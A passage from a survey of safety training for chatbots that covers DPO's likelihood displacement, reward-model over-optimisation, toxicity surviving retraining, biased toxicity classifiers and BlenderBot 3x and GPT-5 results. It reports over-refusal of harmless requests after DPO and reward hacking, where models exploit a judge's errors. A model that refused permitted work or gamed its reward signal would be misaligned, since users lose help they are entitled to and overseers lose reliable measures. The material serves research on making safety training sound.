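| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO, 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with likelihood loss |

Filtering worked better than the added likelihood loss, even though the preferred replies still became less likely. For Llama, their log-likelihood fell by 27.7, which makes the exact wording about a trillion times less likely, but the model refused more often because the probability moved to other refusals. The probability of the preferred reply is therefore not a reliable measure of safety either.

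The filter left only about 18 pairs, so some of its benefit may come from less training. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would have tested this, but the main comparison doesn't include it. The kind of pair clearly matters, though, since refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two compliant replies. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more brought the problem back.

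An added likelihood loss is easier to use because it doesn't discard data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that preferred replies lost little probability under a loss with such a term, but doesn't compare it with a loss that lacks the term. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), adding the ordinary likelihood loss prevents the rejected reply from dominating the total. DPOP's alternative term, which penalises the model only if the preferred reply becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, doesn't prevent this.

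### Over-optimising a proxy

Likelihood displacement is one way a loss can improve without bringing the model closer to the goal the loss stands for. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the DPO objective as a proxy for alignment, and a poor one when the two replies in a pair are hard to tell apart. It proposes looking for weight changes that raise the likelihood of the preferred reply and lower that of the rejected one, rather than only widening the gap between them.

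Optimising a proxy for safety can make a chatbot less safe even without displacement. Suppose one in a thousand of a chatbot's replies is harmful but gets a safety classifier's top score. If the chatbot writes 4 replies and returns the highest-rated one, it returns such a reply about 0.4% of the time. If it chooses from 1,000, it does so 63% of the time. As the chatbot chooses from more replies, the average rating of those it returns keeps rising, but their actual safety eventually declines.

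In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model, a network that scores replies, in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its judgements. They then optimised a language model's replies against the proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by generating many replies and keeping the best. The replies' scores from the proxy kept rising, but their scores from the first reward model rose and then fell. The shape of this rise and fall differed between the two methods and changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

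DPO can also be over-optimised, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and a third pairwise loss, SLiC, for models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

Later results show that the decline can begin early. The experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) include fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to write summaries. By the second pass through the data, the DPO model's win rate against the untrained model was well below 50%. SquareDPO, a variant that measures the distance from the reference model differently, avoided this decline. Its preferred replies still lost probability, but less than under DPO. However, a loss of quality in summaries is weak evidence about whether a model would become less safe.

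### Over-optimisation in safety training

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, provide more relevant evidence. They fine-tuned base models from eight families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, to follow instructions, then trained them on preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured the unsafe-response rate on four sets of harmful prompts and the refusal rate on two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful. They also had a language model rate the quality of ordinary replies.

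DPO and a variant called SafeDPO were among the safest methods, but they refused more harmless requests and gave worse ordinary replies. A developer who measured only unsafe replies would have missed both problems. IPO kept its quality and rarely refused harmless requests, but it gained little safety. Unlike the models of Razin and colleagues, these models did not become more dangerous.

SafeDPO already screens its data by discarding pairs in which both replies are unsafe and reversing pairs in which annotators preferred the unsafe reply. The preferred replies still lost much of their probability, so screening by safety label alone did not stop displacement, perhaps because pairs in which both replies were safe remained.

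Cherednichenko and Klypa also varied $\beta$ on Llama 3.1. At $\beta = 0.01$, which lets the model move very far from its reference, the quality of DPO's replies collapsed. Replies that make no sense can hardly help anyone do harm, and the researchers regard DPO's unsafe-response rate at that setting as uninformative.

Their own loss, Suan, addresses both problems:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y^+,\,y^-\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

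The first term depends on the current odds of the safe reply, not on how far they have moved since training began. If a refusal is already 150 times as likely as the harmful reply before training, DPO still starts with its usual weight of 0.5, before multiplication by $\beta$, while Suan, with $\tau = 1$, gives the pair a weight of 0.0025. The second term limits displacement directly by pulling each reply's probability back towards its reference value. This is necessary because the first term still has a weight of 0.27 for two equally likely refusals and pushes their probabilities apart.

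Suan was nearly as safe as DPO, without DPO's loss of quality or extra refusals. The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but used the published defaults for the other methods. However, Suan also beat DPO and SafeDPO on quality and needless refusals when they varied $\beta$ for all three.

Optimising a proxy for safety is riskiest when the proxy is an automatic judge's scores. Iterative CRINGE trains on labels from a classifier, and the reward-level version of ShaPO takes its targets from a reward model. A model trained with either method could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Refusal training with the ordinary likelihood loss carries less of this risk because the model minimises the loss by reproducing a fixed set of replies that someone has approved.

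### Simpler optimisers and longer-lasting results

A model that is safe at release can also become unsafe later if someone fine-tunes it on new data or compresses it by rounding its weights. Researchers test for this by making such changes and checking whether the unwanted behaviour returns.

In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of optimiser affects results on these tests. They worked on unlearning, not dialogue toxicity. The models had to forget passages from books and news articles, facts about invented authors or knowledge useful for biological weapons. They kept the loss fixed and varied how much information the optimiser used.

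Sophia, the second-order optimiser that performed well in SOUL, uses estimates of curvature. Adam uses only gradients, and a compressed version of Adam keeps only the sign of each entry in its update. A zeroth-order optimiser doesn't compute gradients at all. It moves the weights a short distance $\mu$ back and forth in random directions $u_i$ and estimates the slope from the change in the loss:

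$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(\theta+\mu u_i)-L(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

Models trained with the zeroth-order optimiser forgot less at first, and on the book passages they also lost the most knowledge they were supposed to keep. But they recovered the least of the forgotten text after retraining or rounding to 4 bits. When the researchers rounded weights after training with the loss from *Negative Preference Optimization*, models trained with Sophia recovered more of the forgotten text than those trained with Adam, and models trained with the compressed version of Adam recovered less than either.

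These results contradict the idea that a more powerful optimiser gives a better result in every respect, but they aren't evidence against seeking flat minima. On average, the zeroth-order estimate follows the slope of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over nearby weights. In the earlier one-weight example with $\mu = 0.1$, the smoothed loss at the minimum is 0.005 in the flat valley and 0.05 in the sharp one. FlatGD's penalty on the average gradient is zero at both minima, so it doesn't distinguish them. An optimiser that is worse at lowering the training loss may therefore be better at finding weights that tolerate later changes.

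Lang and colleagues offer some evidence for this explanation. They found that forgetting stayed about the same along a straight line from the weights found by Adam to those found by its compressed variants, but changed along the line from Adam's weights to the zeroth-order solution. This suggests that the zeroth-order optimiser had reached a separate region of the loss.

The zeroth-order models had weaker general ability, so they may have been slower to relearn simply because they were damaged. Results from a hybrid method, which alternates between Adam and the zeroth-order optimiser and ends with the latter, make this explanation less likely. On the book passages, models trained with the hybrid forgot at least as much as those trained with Adam before any retraining, kept their other knowledge, and their forgetting withstood retraining better. The hybrid also did better than SAM, which explicitly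 seeks flat minima. On the weapons-related knowledge, the pure zeroth-order optimiser overtook the hybrid when retraining lasted longer.

### What DPO leaves inside the model

If later training can restore toxicity, the model must still contain whatever produces it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for this in GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI language model. They trained it with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts, its average toxicity score from the Perspective classifier fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with little loss of fluency.

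Much of a language model's knowledge is stored in units called neurons. Each neuron has a key vector and a value vector. When the model's internal vector matches the key vector, the neuron adds its value vector to the internal vector, which makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues used a probe trained to recognise toxic comments to find neurons whose value vectors promote swearing and insults.

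DPO left the toxic neurons almost unchanged. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training was above 0.99 throughout the network. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the internal vector so that it no longer matched the toxic neurons' key vectors. Suppose a neuron adds an insult whenever the match is above zero. If training shifts the match from 0.5 to $-0.1$, the insult disappears even though the neuron is intact, and shifting the match back by 0.6 restores the insult.

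The researchers confirmed this by making a few toxic neurons easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above that of the original model, while fluency stayed the same as after DPO. They suspect DPO changed the model only slightly because it penalises moving away from the reference model, but they did not test this.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. For the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity, this reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Bypassing toxic neurons is therefore a small part of what DPO does.

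Most of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from slight shifts across the whole network. Just over half the neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the rest moved towards it, leaving a modest net reduction. Neurons that promote toxic words became less active, and neurons that promote the opposite became more active. When the researchers copied the activity of all the neurons that moved away from toxicity, the toxicity score fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in Llama and Gemma.

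The correction changes the explanation of where the reduction comes from, but it supports the claim that DPO removes little. In all four models, the value vectors were nearly identical before and after training. Lowering the DPO loss further does not require removing more, because the loss depends only on the probabilities of replies.

### Erasing the difference between toxic and clean text

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove what DPO leaves behind. Their method, REPO, also trains on a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt, but it acts on the internal vectors. A small extra network, the discriminator, reads the vector at each token and guesses whether the token belongs to a toxic or a harmless text. The language model minimises

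$$\alpha\,L_{retain} - (1-\alpha)\,L_{dom}$$

where $L_{dom}$ is the discriminator's error and $L_{retain}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions on harmless text. The discriminator tries to make $L_{dom}$ small and the model tries to make it large. Training succeeds when the vectors for toxic text look like those for harmless text. If they matched exactly in the last layer, the model would predict the same next words after both.

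The table gives the average Perspective score on RealToxicityPrompts before detoxification, after detoxification, and after brief retraining on toxic text. NPO is the loss from *Negative Preference Optimization*. The last column gives the share of the reduction that retraining undid.

| Model | Method | Before | After | After retraining | Reduction undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 29% |
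| GPT-2 medium | DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 46% |
| GPT-2 medium | NPO | 0.513 | 0.230 | 0.377 | 52% |
| Gemma 2B | REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 15% |
| Gemma 2B | DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 25% |
| Gemma 2B | NPO | 0.486 | 0.439 | 0.461 | 47% |

REPO kept more of its effect than DPO after retraining, but still lost some of it. On prompts like those used for training, toxicity rose by almost the same amount under both methods. It rose by 0.053 for REPO and 0.056 for DPO on GPT-2, and by 0.025 for REPO and 0.023 for DPO on Gemma. REPO remained less toxic on these prompts because it had started lower.

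Another test of the mechanism that Lee and colleagues described cancels the average shift that detoxification added to the internal vectors. Toxicity should return if a method only shifted the vectors, but not if it erased the information about toxicity. On Gemma, the toxicity score barely changed for either method, going from 0.215 to 0.217 with REPO and from 0.244 to 0.248 with DPO. On GPT-2, it rose from 0.206 to 0.308 with REPO and from 0.224 to 0.315 with DPO. By this test, REPO did not erase toxicity from GPT-2 any more thoroughly than DPO did.

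REPO's clearest advantage was against adversarial text that an automatic search had found for each model. On GPT-2, such text raised the toxicity score to 0.660 with DPO, higher than the original model's score, but only to 0.208 with REPO. On Gemma, the scores were much closer, at 0.269 with DPO and 0.217 with REPO.

Acting on internal vectors does not guarantee a lasting result. RMU scrambles the vectors for unwanted text, and Circuit Breakers disrupts internal activity linked to harmful output. After retraining on toxic text, Gemma with RMU scored 0.579 and GPT-2 with Circuit Breakers scored 0.678, both higher than before detoxification. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues attribute REPO's better results to the fact that it works on individual tokens. When they averaged the vectors over short segments instead, the changes spread to harmless words and the results got worse. All the models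 tested were text-continuation models, not dialogue models, so the figures may not apply to chatbots.

### Whether Safety_loss has the same weaknesses

None of these studies trained a model with Safety_loss, so its vulnerability to these failures can only be inferred from its formula. It should resist likelihood displacement better than DPO does. DPO lowered refusal rates by training the model to prefer one of two nearly identical refusals, whereas Safety_loss pulls the model towards refusing whenever both references would refuse, provided the clean reference has the larger weight.

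Without that larger weight, the protection can fail. A model that answers every message with an insult that neither reference ever uses diverges from both by 0.693 nats, the maximum. In the three-reply example, the two references diverge from each other by 0.258 nats. With FlatGD's weights of 3 for the clean reference and 2 for the toxic one, the divergence terms total 0.693 for the insulting model and $-0.516$ for a copy of the clean reference, so training favours the copy. With weights of 1 and 2, the totals are $-0.693$ and $-0.516$, so the insulting model has the lower loss.

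Over-optimisation is a more realistic concern, since longer training can also make the model reproduce the references' mistakes more closely. But unlike DPO, Safety_loss does not reward the model for moving ever further from where it started, provided the clean reference has the larger weight. A developer can therefore get a rough idea of how training will turn out by checking in advance how safe the clean reference is.

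Safety_loss offers no particular protection against later retraining. Like DPO, it depends only on the model's output probabilities, so small internal changes can satisfy it without removing what the model has learned. FlatGD's search for flat minima might help, since Lang and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAM made unlearning more resistant to retraining. The FlatGD experiments measured toxicity only immediately after training, so they can't show whether the flatness penalty has this benefit.

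## What classifiers, human judges and deployed chatbots show

Most of the toxicity figures from these experiments come from automatic classifiers. A falling figure can mean that a model's replies have become less toxic, or only that the classifier flags fewer of them. Human judgements and records from deployed chatbots can partly check these figures, but they have problems too.

### From replies to a toxicity rate

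A toxicity classifier is typically a language model trained on comments or conversations that people have labelled. It reads a reply, sometimes with the conversation before it, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that expresses its confidence that the reply is toxic. Researchers choose a threshold, often 0.5, and count the replies that score above it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that a text that scores 0.7 on the Perspective classifier is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more offensive.

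The toxicity rate also depends on the unit being counted. If each of $k$ replies to a conversation has the same independent chance $p$ of being toxic, the share of conversations with at least one toxic reply is $1-(1-p)^k$. The FlatGD paper uses $k = 5$, while Welbl and colleagues use $k = 25$. The table converts the FlatGD results on BAD to other units. Only the middle row contains measured values.

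| Unit | Safety_loss | FlatGD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 3.0% | 1.0% | 66% |
| At least one of 5 replies | 14.2% | 5.1% | 64% |
| At least one of 25 replies | 53.4% | 22.9% | 57% |

In practice the risk varies, because a hostile message is more likely than a friendly one to draw a toxic reply. If toxic replies cluster in a few conversations, the rate per reply is higher than in the first row.

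Text length also affects classifier scores. Welbl and colleagues found that the usual practice of cutting continuations off after 20 tokens could split a word and leave a fragment such as "ass", which set off the classifier. The classifier agreed better with people on longer texts.

### False positives after detoxification

A classifier's mistakes matter more as real toxicity falls. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 20% of a model's replies are toxic, the classifier flags 12.8% of all replies, and 94% of those are toxic. If only 1% are toxic, it flags 1.6%, and most of those are harmless. Cutting real toxicity by a further 90%, to 0.1%, lowers the flagged share only to 1.1%.

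In 2021, Welbl and colleagues detoxified a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering its training data, steering its internal vectors away from toxicity and picking the safest of up to four samples. With all three methods combined, the share of harmless prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 44% to 1%, as measured by the Perspective classifier. People then rated 300 continuations from each version of the model. They agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the continuations with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.75 to be harmless.

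These methods don't use a safety loss, but the same problem could affect FlatGD. With the imaginary classifier above, a flagged share of 1.0% could be all false positives. In that case, a fall in the flagged share from 3.0% to 1.0% would mean real toxicity had fallen from 3.4% to zero, so a classifier's errors can also hide part of an improvement.

### Dialects and minority groups

False positives were more common for some kinds of text than others. Among continuations from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Perspective also flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in White-aligned English. When the researchers used such tweets as prompts for the filtered model, 22% of the African-American English prompts led to at least one flagged continuation, compared with 14% of the White-aligned prompts. Human raters saw no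 such gap, giving average toxicity ratings of 0.02 (standard error 0.03) and 0.04 (standard error 0.04).

A biased classifier can also damage the model. In the same study, filtering the training data raised the likelihood loss most on text about women and ethnic minorities and on text in African-American English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that detoxification made models less useful for African-American English and for text that mentions minority identities, and attributed this to misleading correlations in the toxicity data sets.

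A safety loss can pick up the same correlations. If the word "gay" is more common in replies labelled toxic than in those labelled safe, the toxic reference model will tend to give it a higher probability than the clean one. Minimising Safety_loss then makes the dialogue model avoid the word even in harmless replies. A classifier with the same bias would give the model's replies lower toxicity scores as a result.

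### Judges that share data and judges that disagree

Iterative CRINGE is the clearest case of a classifier that isn't independent, since the same classifier selected training examples and scored the results. Sharing training data with the models can also make a classifier less independent, though to a lesser degree. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, used a classifier trained on BAD, the Build it Break it Fix it data and Wikipedia comments. If the ParlAI classifier in the FlatGD experiments was trained on the same data, it shared two of these three data sets with the models it scored. The models could then have learned the same labelling mistakes as the classifier.

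Meade and colleagues also used Perspective and a list of offensive words. Perspective scores only the reply, so it can miss a polite "I agree" after a racist remark. They relied mainly on the classifier trained on BAD, citing concerns that results from Perspective are hard to reproduce.

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the answer depends on the judge. The table gives the share of each of three kinds of toxic reply that two widely used services detected.

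| Kind of toxic reply | Perspective | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a toxic message | 84.0% | 69.5% |
| Expressing a biased opinion about a person or group | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Ignoring signs that the user is at risk | 19.7% | 36.5% |

If one chatbot often agrees with abuse and another expresses prejudice equally often, Perspective would rate the prejudiced chatbot as safer, while OpenAI's service would favour the one that agrees with abuse. Both services would fail to flag most replies that overlook a user's talk of self-harm.

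Judges can also disagree about how toxic a model is but agree about whether its toxicity rose or fell. In the ShaPO experiments, the two judges gave the DPO model very different unsafe-response rates on the four other benchmarks, but recorded similar drops when the researchers added SAM. Comparisons between models under one judge are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the models fail in similar ways.

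Training can lower toxicity even when the judge that supplies the labels is poor. Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on conversations in which 30% of the replies were toxic. The chatbot then gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic messages. Removing the replies that OpenAI's service flagged lowered this to 38.0%, replacing them with suitable safe replies lowered it to 27.5%, and adding DPO on the safe and toxic versions of those replies lowered it to 15.4%. The rate was 8.8% when no toxic replies were injected into the training data. DPO therefore seems to have reduced toxicity beyond the examples the service had caught.

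Another classifier judged the replies in that experiment, and it was trained on the same data that the researchers used to make the chatbots toxic. They tuned it to avoid false alarms, so it missed many toxic replies. In testing, 91% of the replies it flagged were toxic, but it flagged only 60% of the toxic replies. If the chatbots' replies resembled the test data, their real toxicity rates were about 1.5 times as high as the reported rates.

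### Human comparisons of LOT and FlatGD

In their tests of LOT, Khalatbari and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of replies and asked which was better on toxicity, fluency, relevance and engagingness. They report that LOT was more than three times as safe as the BlenderBot fine-tuned on all of BAD and nearly twice as safe as Defender. On the ParlAI classifier, both baselines had toxicity scores more than four times LOT's. LOT was therefore safer by both measures, but its advantage over Defender was much larger on the classifier.

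The judges disagreed more sharply with the automatic measure of fluency. Defender's replies had a perplexity of 8.1, close to LOT's 7.3, yet by the human judgements LOT was nearly six times as fluent. A reply can have low perplexity under another language model and still be a poor answer to the user.

Khalatbari and colleagues compared FlatGD with each baseline on 50 randomly selected conversations. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of replies, and the majority decided which was more toxic. FlatGD was judged less toxic than every baseline, by what the paper calls a large margin. With 50 pairs, however, a win rate near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so even a 64% win rate would be barely distinguishable from chance. Using three judges per pair makes each verdict more reliable but doesn't increase the number of conversations.

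Toxic replies are also too rare for a sample of this size. If 3.0% of the Safety_loss model's replies are toxic and 1.0% of FlatGD's are, 50 pairs would contain about two toxic replies, and in about 48 pairs neither reply would be toxic by the classifier's standard. If the judges preferred FlatGD by a large margin, they must have applied a broader standard of toxicity or reacted to something else, such as tone or relevance.

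An example from the paper shows how this could happen. A user complains that colleagues have falsely accused him of something. The CRINGE model replies with a question about his spare time, the Safety_loss model with one about what he does for a living, and the FlatGD model with one about whether he has told his boss. None is toxic, but FlatGD's is the most relevant.

A study would need about 760 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between toxicity rates of 3% and 1% at the usual 5% significance level. It could use fewer if it picked hostile conversations.

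It also helps to ask judges about quality separately, because safety can improve while quality gets worse, or the reverse. Meade and colleagues added examples of safe conversations to the prompt of OPT-30B, a language model from Meta. On ProsocialDialog, judges found replies generated with these examples more prosocial in 71% of pairs and less prosocial in 9%, but more engaging in only 35% and less engaging in 46%. On another data set of unsafe messages, the examples made replies both more prosocial and more engaging.

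### The trade-off score

Khalatbari and colleagues also wanted to show that FlatGD does not sacrifice quality for safety. They combined toxicity with either fluency or diversity in a single trade-off score, where lower is better. They first scaled each measurement $v$ with the softmax function and then took a weighted average of the two results:

$$v_{scaled} = \frac{e^{v}}{\sum_i e^{v_i}}, \qquad \tau = w\,v_1 + (1-w)\,v_2$$

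Softmax is a poor way to put measurements on a common scale because its output depends on their differences in raw units. Toxicity lies between 0 and 1, so softmax almost erases even large differences. Perplexity can differ by several points, and softmax turns a 5-point difference into a ratio of about 150 to 1. A model's score therefore depends heavily on which other models are in the comparison.

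Suppose model B is less toxic but less fluent than model A, and model C is much worse than both. The table gives their scores with $w = 0.5$.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Score, A and B only | Score, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 8 | 0.396 | 0.159 |
| B | 0.05 | 9 | 0.604 | 0.146 |
| C | 0.36 | 15 | – | 0.695 |

When only A and B are compared, A scores better because B's loss of fluency outweighs its gain in safety. Adding C puts B ahead, although A and B haven't changed. C's perplexity is so high that it stretches the fluency scale, which shrinks the difference between A and B to almost nothing. B then appears to lose less fluency than A for its gain in safety, even though B is less fluent.

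The formula also adds diversity with a positive weight. Higher diversity is better, so this rewards repetitive models unless the researchers reversed its sign first. Either way, the published scores don't follow from the printed formula. Scaled values should sum to 1 across the models, and so should their weighted average, but the sums for the five models range from 0.54 to 0.94. The scaling may have included other models or used a different formula.

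FlatGD has the best score in all six comparisons. Since the paper gives no separate figures for fluency and diversity, readers can't tell whether FlatGD's replies were better than the Safety_loss model's or only less toxic.

### BlenderBot 3x and its users

The best public evidence about a safety loss in a deployed chatbot comes from Meta. In August 2022, the company opened BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, to adults in the United States. Xu, Ju and colleagues used those conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, with the CRINGE loss (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

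About a quarter of the conversations in the data were adversarial, meaning that Meta's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of each conversation's messages. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's messages in these conversations inappropriate, against 0.6% in the others. Users marked only 0.1% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, about a tenth of the crowdworkers' overall rate, because giving feedback was optional. Of the messages that users marked inappropriate, crowdworkers rated 46% as good.

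Meta's old safety classifier detected unsafe messages in this data with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 51, compared with 80 to 94 on the older data sets. Part of the drop occurred because the classifier had already blocked the unsafe chatbot replies it detected, leaving only those it had missed. Retraining on the new data raised the score to 98.

Before training the full model, Xu and colleagues tried several methods on a version with 3 billion parameters. A reward model, trained mainly on human ratings, labelled old replies as good or bad. The likelihood loss then made the good replies more likely, and CRINGE made the bad ones less likely. The researchers added further safety examples to this basic method. The table shows the reward model's ratings of the replies, their word overlap with replies written by experts (F1), and the share of replies to the most hostile conversations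 that the new safety classifier classified as safe.

| Training | Reward-model rating | F1 | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 16.5 | 64.2% |
| Basic CRINGE method | 90.4% | 17.5 | 59.8% |
| Basic method, unsafe replies as extra negatives | 71.3% | 12.3 | 64.8% |
| Basic method, varied safe replies | 87.7% | 15.6 | 99.4% |
| Basic method, safe replies plus examples of when not to use them | 90.4% | 17.2 | 99.6% |

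The extra negative examples barely improved the original model's safety and often made the replies incoherent. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model had too few good examples of what to say about sensitive subjects. Training it to change the subject solved the safety problem, but it then changed the subject too often. CRINGE helped correct this by lowering the probability of the stock reply in harmless conversations. The same classifier chose the unsafe examples and scored the results, so the 99% figures may be too high.

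Most of the basic CRINGE method's improvement in quality came from training on good replies. Training only on those with the likelihood loss gave a reward-model rating of 90.3%, against 90.4% when CRINGE also penalised bad replies, though CRINGE raised F1 from 16.6 to 17.5.

Xu and colleagues ran three rounds of CRINGE on the full model, using the reward model and the new safety classifier to choose the examples. Crowdworkers then compared the old and new models on 213 conversations. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, and the share of inappropriate ones fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. These conversations had harmless contexts, so they did not test how the model handles hostile users.

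In the public deployment, users marked 0.15% of the old model's replies as inappropriate and 0.07% of the new model's. Both models had the new safety classifier as a filter, so the filter doesn't explain the difference. But the figures come from only 957 conversations. If these were as long as earlier ones and split evenly between the models, users made about nine complaints about the old model and four about the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The new model had also learned from thousands of real conversations, so even a reliable difference might not be due to the loss.

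Records from a deployed chatbot can show that a failure occurs and which situations provoke it. Without a control group of similar users talking to a different model over the same period, they can't show what caused a change in the failure rate. At the rates crowdworkers found for BlenderBot 3, a drop in the share of adversarial conversations from 26% to 10% would lower the overall share of inappropriate messages from about 1.1% to 0.8%, even if the model stayed the same. Xu and colleagues saw such a shift in users' behaviour, with far fewer adversarial conversations in a small trial before launch than after press and social media coverage drew attention to the chatbot.

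### Safe completions in GPT-5

Newer assistants face a wider range of requests than BlenderBot did, and developers have begun to train them to do more than refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a general shift in research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made this change in GPT-5.

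The method first fine-tunes the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The reward for a reply is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ earns only 0.1, while safe general guidance with $h = 0.6$ earns 0.6. Unlike the DPO loss, this reward gives the model a reason to find a good replacement for a harmful answer.

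Maximising the reward does not always produce the safest reply. A slightly unsafe answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$ gets a reward of 0.63, more than the safe guidance. The scores are also only a proxy, so better optimisation can exploit errors in the models that assign them.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a smaller reasoning model that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. A grading model then rated their replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same on clearly harmless or malicious prompts, though replies to malicious prompts about illicit activity were slightly less safe. Among replies rated safe, those to malicious prompts became more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale.

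The grader applied the same safety policy used to reward replies in training, so OpenAI also asked people who hadn't seen the policy to judge replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. These judges rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion replies more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

Among the released products, reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's replies as safe, compared with 85% for its predecessor o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals. But GPT-5 also had a different architecture, different training data and greater general ability, so the 5-point gain can't be credited to the new safety objective alone. The controlled experiment gives a better estimate of the objective's effect, about 3 points.
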